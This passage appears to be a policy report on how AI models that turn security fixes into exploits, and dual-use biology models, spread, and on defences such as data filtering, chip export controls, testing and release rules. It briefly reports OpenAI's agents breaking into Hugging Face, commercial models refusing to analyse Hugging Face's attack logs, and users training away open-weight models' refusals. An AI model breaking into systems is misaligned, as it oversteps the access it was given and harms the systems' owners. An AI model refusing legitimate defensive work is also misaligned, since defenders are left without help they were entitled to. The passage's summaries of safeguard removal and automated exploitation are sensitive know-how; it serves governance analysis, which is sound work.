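A fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. The *patch gap* is the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. In the past, few attackers could exploit this gap because working backwards from a fix to an attack took a lot of time and expertise.

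*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 tried to build attacks on six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the model received only information that was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced a working attack on all six. It had up to 48 hours for each, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards intervened.

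The researchers say they imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker seems unlikely to have the money for the Firefox work. It cost more than $100,000 in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic practice environment. An attacker would need some of the same preparation. After that, each new release costs only about $1,000 to attack, so a criminal group could recover the investment over many releases.

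The model's attacks on the most recent versions needed both the published fixes and a separate flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its October 27 release, so later attacks of this kind should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about $100,000. They warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, but the failure shows that a patch gap is not enough by itself to make every browser vulnerable.

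Both browsers now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough. If Mozilla published fixes at random times during the week and included each one in the next release, 71 per cent of them (5 days out of 7) would be public for more than 48 hours before users could install them, and 93 per cent for more than 12 hours. Some users would take days longer to restart their browsers.

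Developers can shorten the gap by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship. Mozilla already hides some of the tests that come with a fix, because they can reveal how to trigger the flaw. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), from Mozilla, reports that the company also ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after an update, to protect people who are slow to install it. Thomas, in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*, reports a further plan from October 29 to avoid publishing certain fixes at the same time. An attacker often needs one flaw to get into the browser and another to get out of the compartment that contains each web page, so Mozilla wants to stagger the fixes for the two. This may leave one of the flaws unfixed for longer.

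Keeping source code secret may not protect companies. Ament and colleagues cite Anthropic's demonstration that Mythos could work backwards from fixes in Windows, using the finished program instead of its source code. Ament and colleagues had not tested whether open-weight models could do the same.

A fix that users installed in July was therefore more useful than the same fix published in September. Few people outside the restricted programs could have turned the fix into an attack in July, but by September anyone with GLM-5.3 and enough computing power could try.

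### Whether AI favors attackers

If AI makes flaws easy to find, it is natural to expect attackers to benefit more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI models can remove an advantage that attackers have had over software developers (a *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about). Attackers could spend months of expert work on finding one bug that automated tools had missed. When a model can find the same bugs cheaply, developers can search their own code and remove them. They can also search new code before releasing it, when no attacker has seen it. One fix protects everybody who installs the update.

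This works only if the developers fix nearly everything that an attacker's model could find. Suppose that they fix a share *q* of those flaws, and that the attacker's search would have turned up *k* of them in the original code. If the two searches are independent, the chance that the attacker is left with nothing is

q^k

With q = 90 per cent and k = 10, this is about 35 per cent, and with q = 99 per cent it is about 90 per cent. The real odds may be better for defenders, since similar models tend to find the same flaws and developers have probably fixed the ones that are easiest for the attacker to find.

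But defenders have to search again with every stronger model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox. Several generations of models had examined the browser by November, yet OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 critical flaws, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. On Linux, it wrote working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, while GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 exploits with the same tools. Defenders again had the stronger model first, so they now have another set of flaws to repair before the capability spreads.

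Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favors defenders, but only if they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Mozilla can do both, because it controls its own code and Firefox can update itself. Most of the world's software has neither advantage, so Mozilla's optimism, though reasonable for browsers, is premature for much other software.

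### Defenders without enough staff

Volunteer maintainers get free tools more easily than they get time. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible, because unreviewed reports would only add to an overloaded maintainer's queue, but it means the most overloaded projects don't benefit. They would gain more from paid staff who can check reports and write patches. Anthropic has begun to support this through Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation.

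A hospital writes little of its own software, so a model that finds flaws in source code is of limited use to it. It is short of people who can install updates, replace equipment that no longer gets them, and keep treating patients in the meantime. Anthropic recommends measures that work even when a patch is late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, turning off unnecessary features and keeping thorough logs. These measures cost far less than a break-in, but someone has to set them up and read the logs.

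Governments of poorer countries may have this problem across every ministry and utility. They can use patches that Mozilla or Microsoft wrote, but they have to install them themselves, and money for foreign software licenses would not pay for that work. Toner suggests a very large training effort for operators of essential infrastructure, which would probably help these countries more than access to Mythos.

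jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that GLM-5.3-Flash needs so little human help that people can run attacks in a loop, day and night. If so, small organizations such as rural clinics can no longer rely on skilled attackers ignoring them, because an attacker doesn't have to choose between a clinic and a bank.

### Why months help less in biology

The same reasoning applies to biology, but the defenses take much longer. If a defense takes D months to build, and defenders start when the first model gains the ability, people remain exposed for

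E = max(0, D − L)

months after the ability spreads. For a software fix that takes four months, a lag of five months reduces E to zero. For a biological defense that takes three years, a lag of six months leaves 30 months of exposure.

The three-year figure is an illustration, and hardly a pessimistic one. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast, and developers already knew which virus to target. Nobody can make a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker has not yet designed, which is why Toner wants broader vaccines and treatments. Better air filtration would work against many airborne pathogens, including unknown ones, but it would require refitting millions of buildings.

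In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. The software already exists, so a willing company could start within months. But a buyer refused by one company can try another, so nearly every supplier in the world needs to screen, and that requires laws and international agreements.

Defenders can do some useful work in a lag of months. Governments can buy masks that manufacturers already produce, or persuade the largest DNA suppliers to tighten their checks. In the example above, the six-month lag cuts the period of exposure by a sixth. A well-run browser team can finish its defenses before the capability spreads, but six months is far too short for society to do the same.

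Forecasting could give defenders more time. Suppose a defensive program takes three years, and the capability spreads six months after the first model gains it. If governments start the program when that first model gains the capability, the public is exposed for 30 months. If they start two years earlier, the exposure falls to 6 months. Toner thinks the warning has already come for models that help beginners create known pathogens. She cites OpenAI's assessment that its models were on the verge of giving meaningful help of this kind.

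Biology is also where her case against long-lasting controls is weakest. If the defenses take years and one failure could kill millions, each extra year of delay may justify serious drawbacks, even though the controls would still become more intrusive and less effective as costs fell, as she argues.

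## Limiting computing power and training data

Biological defenses can take years to develop, so restricting one model gives defenders too little time unless something also slows the other builders. Every builder needs computing power and training data. The American government limits access to computing power by controlling exports of AI chips, and some developers remove dangerous material from the text their models learn from.

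### What a shortage of chips does

The time T that a training run takes is roughly

T = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of operations in the run, N is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can do per second, and u is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 10^15 operations a second at a precision that developers commonly use for training. If u is 40 per cent, the times are:

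| Chips | Run of 10^24 operations | Run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A training run of 10^26 operations is hundreds of times larger than the one that produced GPT-3. If a developer had only 750 chips, the model would be obsolete long before training finished. Chip controls therefore limit the size of the model that even a well-funded rival can train in a reasonable time.

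Limits on chips also reduce the number of training runs a developer can do. Developers find better training methods through experiments, many of which fail, and a company that needs all its chips for one big run can't do many experiments. Post-training also uses chips, because a model that learns by trial and error has to produce many attempts. Answering customers takes chips too, so a developer short of them has to choose between serving its users and training its next model.

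A company that lacks the chips to serve many customers may have an extra reason to publish its model's weights, since the people who download them supply the hardware. Chip controls barely affect these people, because they can rent a server.

### The American rules

By 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China wherever the chips were going, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The government then loosened one part of these controls and tightened another.

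In January 2026, the United States loosened its export controls on chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decides case by case whether to license exports of these chips to China. It previously presumed that it would refuse. An exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and ship no more than half as many to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. So do H200s for a Chinese company's data center outside China, even though the same company might get a license to use them in China.

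Chinese companies could also rent chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese developer could therefore train its model in a Southeast Asian data center, using chips it might not have been allowed to import.

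A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this gap. Suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that data centers already providing more than this have 90 days to get a license, and that the rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt from the five-country requirement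 if they file monthly reports.

Linked data centers that share work count as one. This rule works for controlling large training runs, which need thousands of chips in close communication. But a company that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers may stay under the limit at every one. The company could not easily combine those chips for a large training run, but it could use them to serve customers or to generate practice attempts for post-training.

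The January and November policies are in tension. If Nvidia ships 200,000 H200s to American customers, the January cap allows up to 100,000 to go to China, more than 130 times the number that triggers the rental rule. The effect of the controls will depend heavily on how many licenses the bureau grants.

The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. That rule, which was never enforced, would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this requirement is gone. The government can still use export-control law to restrict access to a model, as it did in its June order on Anthropic's models.

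### What the controls have achieved so far

There is good evidence that Chinese developers want more chips than they can easily get at home. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies train models in overseas data centers and that a new US rule will hurt them. It also mentions reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. One company under suspicion is Singapore-based Megaspeed International, which supplies Chinese firms with computing power from Southeast Asia.

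It is much harder to estimate how many months the controls have added to the lag. Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best American models in cyber in 2026, with the controls in place. Without them, the lag might have been two months or about the same. Renting, smuggling and distillation all weakened the controls during that period, so the measured lag is poor evidence of what strict enforcement would do. The November rule is too recent to have affected any of the models measured.

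### A cap on the best model and a delay in matching one

Toner's distinction between limiting the most advanced AI and limiting a fixed ability also applies to chip controls. These controls do much more to keep a rival's best models behind than to stop a particular ability, such as writing browser exploits, from spreading.

Suppose a model with ability C needs 100 units of computing power today, and that this requirement falls sixfold each year. The leader has 100 units. Its rival would also have had 100, but chip controls leave it with 20.

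| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units needed for ability C | 100 | 17 | 3 |
| Can the rival (20 units) build C? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leader's best model, in today's units | 100 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Rival's best model, in today's units | 20 | 120 | 720 |

The rival's best model stays a factor of five behind while the controls hold, because better methods help both sides equally. But if the requirement for C falls sixfold a year, the rival gains C after ln 5 / ln 6 years, or about 11 months, and keeps it. The delay would be about 18 months if the requirement fell threefold a year, and 7 months if it fell sixteenfold. To keep C from the rival permanently, the government would have to tighten the controls sixfold every year.

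So chip controls can help an American defender keep a better model than a Chinese attacker has, but they can't keep the abilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026 scarce for long. The calculation also assumes that the rival trains its model without distilling another developer's.

### Watching the largest clusters

A government can also use computing power as a source of information. Pilz and colleagues argue that the largest users of computing power usually reach dangerous abilities first, so overseeing them would address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They suggest that governments require these users to test large models for dangerous abilities, monitor large deployments, and share what they learn, so that defenders can start preparing early.

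The export rules already produce some of the necessary records. Exporters must check who owns a data center's customers, and the monthly reports for the five new countries list the buyer, the type of chip, the quantity and the total processing performance. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. With such records, officials could see that a company was assembling enough chips to train a model like Mythos Preview, but they would still have to test the model to find out what it could do.

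A simple way to choose which models to test is to set a threshold on total training compute, such as 10^26 operations. This covers most frontier models and exempts small companies. But the threshold goes out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then a year later developers can match a model trained at the threshold with only 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

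Post-training creates a more immediate problem. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on initial training, then another 6 × 10^24 on practice that teaches the model to write exploits. The total rises by a tenth and stays below the threshold, though the model has gained a dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 shows that this can happen, because all of its gains over GLM-5.2 came from Z.ai's post-training. Even if GLM-5.2 had been above a threshold and its developer had tested it in June, the tests would have shown that it was poor at building exploits, and the developer would have had to test again in August.

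A company other than the original developer may also download published weights, post-train them, and report only its own small share of the total computing. Regulators could include the original training in the count and require new tests after any substantial post-training, but many small post-training runs would be hard to spot from chip records.

Small biological models fall far below such thresholds. In an October 2026 study of models that learn patterns in protein sequences, the largest model had 3 billion weights and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. Assuming the usual six operations per weight per token, its training took about 6 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of 10^26.

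### Removing knowledge before training

Once users have trained away an open-weight model's refusals, it answers using whatever it learned in its initial training. Unlearning seldom helps for long, since a few hundred steps (adjustments of the weights) of further training usually restore the knowledge. *Data filtering* removes the dangerous documents before training, so the model never learns the material and lacks the knowledge to answer even if someone removes its refusals.

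In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion more in a final phase with extra instructional and specialist material. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.

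The strong filter removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the general text and 9.36 per cent of the final phase. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones and reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer to a question about dual-use biology separately. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of dual-use biology for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid those safeguards but did not restore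 the filtered knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle. The dataset they used, together with its test questions, had cost its creators over $200,000, and it covered only fairly harmless material. Assembling a dangerous collection would take considerable expertise, and an attacker who had it might not need the model much.

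Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using material that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, and filtered models answered them well when given scientific abstracts containing the answers. A post-training method that disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts. The developer of a closed model could make use of this weakness by filtering the training data and giving the missing papers only to vetted biologists.

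### Follow-up studies in 2026

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text, because a long article on public health may contain only one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging, though these models were tiny by 2026 standards.

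In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the medical documents they had removed. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a model with about a billion weights back to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but the attacker still needs only about twenty books' worth of text.

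Maiwald and colleagues removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data of the protein models that worry biosecurity researchers most directly. The models, especially the larger ones, got worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good with other proteins. However, training the largest model on the missing sequences restored its ability on viral tasks and cost between $47 and $79. The sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

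These results make the data itself a natural place for controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much it would add to dangerous abilities, with rules for newly created data. Withholding new data from the public also withholds it from every developer, including those that would never filter their training data, but data that is already public cannot be recalled.

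### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. If a developer removes virology papers, for example, the model is unlikely to work out a laboratory protocol for a particular virus from the remaining text.

No such boundary separates hacking from ordinary programming. A developer can remove published exploits and security papers from the training data, but the model would still learn much of the skill from ordinary code. Removing that skill would also mean removing much of the programming ability that customers pay for.

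*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that keeps knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and one programming language in separate modules, so that a developer could switch each module on or off for different customers. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its data out of training. But the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the main model. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a developer can separate the ability to write an exploit, only the knowledge that security researchers write about.

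A model trained without security papers could also develop hacking skill by trying thousands of attacks on test programs and learning from those that succeed. In biology, somebody has to do each experiment in a laboratory, which is slow, so the model has far fewer results to learn from.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Whom it binds | Time it might add | Legitimate use it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
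| Chip controls | Developers that depend on American-controlled chips | 7 to 18 months in the example above, less with smuggling or distillation | Ordinary AI work in restricted countries, and customer checks elsewhere |
| Monitoring large clusters | The few companies that own or rent them | No delay, but an earlier start for defenders | Little beyond paperwork and some loss of confidentiality |
| Filtering training data | Developers that choose to do it | None once an unfiltered model of equal ability is public | Help with virology for students and researchers |
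| Restricting new pathogen data | Everyone who would have trained on it | Possibly years, if the data stays private | Slower work for biologists without access |

For cyber capabilities, chip controls and monitoring look more useful than filtering training data. Both can delay developers of general-purpose AI, where hacking skill arises, and a few extra months can be enough for a software company to finish fixing vulnerabilities. They also burden many people who have nothing to do with hacking, such as a Chinese hospital that wants to use AI to read scans or a Brazilian university that now has to wait for a license.

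Filtering is more useful in biology, where it removes a narrow body of knowledge that most users would not miss. But an attacker will choose the model with the most of this knowledge. If the three strongest open-weight developers filter out virology and a fourth, three months behind them, does not, filtering delays the attacker by at most three months.

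## Rules that bind every developer

As with filtering, once one developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous ability, attackers can download that model, however careful the other developers are.

### The first release

Suppose five developers have models that can write browser exploits, and each will publish its weights with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

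1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If one of the five never publishes, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.8^4, or 59 per cent. If a rule instead lowers every developer's probability to 0.05, the chance falls to 23 per cent. An imperfect rule that covers every developer can therefore lower the chance more than complete restraint by one. The chance also rises with the number of capable developers, which grows as training gets cheaper. With ten developers, each at 0.2, the chance is 89 per cent.

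Real developers watch each other, so their choices aren't independent. Suppose an industry norm against publishing such models has an even chance of holding. Each developer publishes with probability 0.02 if it holds and 0.38 if it collapses. Each developer's average probability is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one release is now about 50 per cent, because most releases happen together after the norm collapses. If all five always made the same choice, the chance would be 20 per cent.

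Rivalry has the opposite effect, because a developer may publish to win the users its competitors turn away. In the extreme case, there is room for only one open alternative, and exactly one of the five developers always publishes it. Each still publishes with probability 0.2, but a release is certain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes openness as the way Chinese companies behind the frontier won trust and users, at the cost of revenue. Restrictions elsewhere can strengthen this incentive. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai) reported that the restrictions had created an opportunity for Chinese rivals.

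The order of releases also matters. Suppose the five developers would publish after 5, 7, 9, 12 and 18 months. A rule that binds only the last four would not delay the first release, while one that binds only the first developer would delay it by two months, and one that binds the first three would delay it by seven. It therefore matters most whether a rule binds the developers most likely to publish first. For cyber capability in mid-2026, those were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

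### Testing before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on testing new models. The order asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before other partners get access (Gold, 2026, *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*). A draft from May had allowed 90 days. The government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) says the director of the National Security Agency controls the designation. Sharing is voluntary, and under its own terms the order cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing.

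In August the administration settled the details with the leading companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and exempts American companies' open-weight models. It would probably apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not to Meta or SpaceX.

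This exemption seems backwards. A closed developer can still withdraw its model if the government finds a problem late, but the developer of an open-weight model has only one chance to make the right decision about release. The exemption may have made little practical difference in 2026, since the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and the framework would not have covered them anyway.

Removing the exemption would not be enough, because the framework tests for "state-of-the-art" ability. An open-weight model is usually some months behind the best closed ones. By the time it can write browser exploits, the best closed models can do more, and that ability no longer counts as state of the art. An American equivalent of GLM-5.3 could therefore have escaped testing even though it nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. To cover such a model, the government would also have to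 test for fixed abilities, whether or not they are still state of the art.

Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. Executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up later. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework in mid-October (Conner, 2026), so a small developer that had not seen the rules could hardly follow them.

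OpenAI wants the law to require CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. This would bind American developers that now opt out of voluntary testing. But as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* observes, it would also favor large, well-funded companies and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Criminals could still download those models.

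### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a regulator can refuse permission to release a model. The European Union's AI Act does not go that far, but it gives regulators some of the same power. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

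The Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, but only if their models don't pose a systemic risk. Its threshold is low enough that it can cover the Chinese models trained with the most compute, which used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. A threshold of 10^26 would miss every Chinese model released by late October.

The European Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can fine the developer and stop European companies from offering the model, so its power depends on how much the developer wants European business. A company that earns little in Europe could ignore the Commission and publish its model.

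Licensing also has a political drawback. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who don't cause them, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. The directive against Fable 5, issued ten days after Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing, arguably did all three. A licensing law passed by Congress would avoid the third problem, and companies could challenge a refusal in court, but officials would still decide which software people may publish.

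### Conditions on publishing weights

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. A company would need a license to export the weights of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the global top ten on one of several measures. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the draft would require a license for some AI tools that find vulnerabilities. It would ban exports of certain tools that generate malicious code and can attack essential infrastructure, defense or core government systems.

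These are the first rules in this section aimed at the developers most likely to publish first. Their effect will depend on what they cover. ChinaTalk counts four recent Chinese models above 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is well below that size, so only the top-ten test or the rules on cyber tools could have covered it. The draft also does not cover technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final.

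The licenses may also be a formality. The ministry has proposed automatic licenses for open-source releases, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Beijing would then mostly learn who was publishing what. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, but the rest of the rules were still a draft in mid-November.

Some Chinese developers have changed their releases anyway. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported on November 17 that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The draft may not be the only cause, since Tencent released its model only a few weeks after the announcement and must have planned it earlier. It is also unclear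 how long the changes will last. If a company only trained its model to refuse to help with attacks, users can undo that training, as they did with GLM-5.3.

China's government has its own reasons to restrict exports. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. But refusing an export license keeps the weights from criminals just as well whether the government does it to protect trade secrets or for safety. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) wrote in August that Beijing was promoting both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them.

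The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses against distillation, and support for American competitors. A procurement ban can protect a government office that might otherwise send its data to a Chinese service or rely on a Chinese model, but it doesn't restrict attackers, who don't buy software through the government.

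### What people would lose without open weights

A drawback of restricting publication is that outsiders can study only what the developer lets them see. Researchers who have a model's weights can retrain it, examine its internal workings and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Epoch AI was able to use GLM-5.3 to test how fast an attacker might exploit Firefox's published fixes because it didn't need anyone's approval to use the model.

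Open weights also protect privacy, because a hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that businesses also gain control over deployment and running costs. Defenders who lack privileged access can get help immediately from an open model, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to analyze its attack logs.

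Kapoor and Narayanan cite older tools such as fuzzers as a precedent. Fuzzers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Such tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defense. This is a good argument for publishing models that find flaws. It is weaker for models like GLM-5.3, which can sometimes also turn a crash into an attack. With a fuzzer, an expert usually has to do that step.

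If the best models are available only through a few American companies, those companies have the power to decide who may use them and at what price. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, points to start-ups and research institutions around the world that use Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. Open weights reduce users' dependence on developers but don't end it. Users can keep the copy they have, but they rely on a few developers for the next version, and Alibaba has shown that a developer can stop publishing.

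Not all of these benefits require the newest model. A researcher studying safeguards or a hospital summarizing records can often use last year's model, but a security team facing attackers with current tools may need the latest one. A delay of several months for the strongest exploit-writing models therefore seems defensible if small defenders can get into the access programs in the meantime. An indefinite ban on powerful open-weight models would be much harder to justify, because everyone on the list would eventually lose some benefit.

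### Slowing the training

Limits on training apply before any model has the dangerous ability, but again, one company can limit only its own training. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 a few days before OpenAI disclosed the pause, and it still published the weights later that month. OpenAI's pause was meant to make its own agents safer, and it could do that whatever Z.ai did.

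A pause by the leader alone can leave defenders with less time. Suppose the leader would train a model with ability C in January and a rival would publish one in June. Defenders with access to the leader's model would have five months to prepare. If the leader pauses for two months before reaching C, it gets there in March, but the rival still publishes in June, so defenders have only three months. The loss is smaller if the rival learns by distilling the leader's models, because the pause then slows the rival too. If both pause for two months, defenders keep their five months and the ability first appears two months later.

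The main reason for developers to coordinate is that one developer's restrictions do not stop others from building similar capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies, takes up the same theme. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators are the easiest of the three proposals to adopt alone, because a company can admit them without falling behind.

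Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, and no Chinese developer signed it. An auditor might catch a company that breaks its own rules, but could not stop a company outside the accord from publishing a dangerous model.

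### Chips and uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that voluntary pauses cannot stop governments from racing to build powerful AI. They want governments to treat dangerous AI somewhat like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. To keep it from terrorists and small hostile states, they propose tracking AI chips and stopping smugglers, guarding the weights of the most advanced models, and giving companies incentives to block misuse. They don't expect to keep AI from a superpower, so they propose deterrence for that case, in which each side knows that its rival could sabotage any AI project the rival found threatening.

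They compare chips to uranium, because governments that secured uranium could enforce limits on who built a bomb. The comparison works better on some points than on others:

| Point of comparison | Nuclear weapons | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Making another copy | Takes more of the same material | Takes only storage |
| Amount needed for a given result | Roughly fixed by physics | Falls every year |
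| Civilian use | Less than 10% of the world's energy | Nearly every industry |
| Visible signs | Large, distinctive plants | Large training clusters, but ordinary computers for a small model |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear non-proliferation system an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them, and the article argues that AI has no such input. Chips come closest, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced chips on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But people smuggle chips, and Chinese manufacturers may learn to make their own.

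Chips are a bigger barrier to building a model than that reply suggests. A terrorist group could not easily obtain ten thousand H100s and train something like Mythos Preview. But it doesn't need to if somebody publishes the weights. A country that gives away uranium has less left, and the recipient can build only so many bombs, whereas a developer that publishes weights still has them and can supply every group in the world. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* can therefore keep an ability from terrorists only while no developer publishes the weights of a model that has it.

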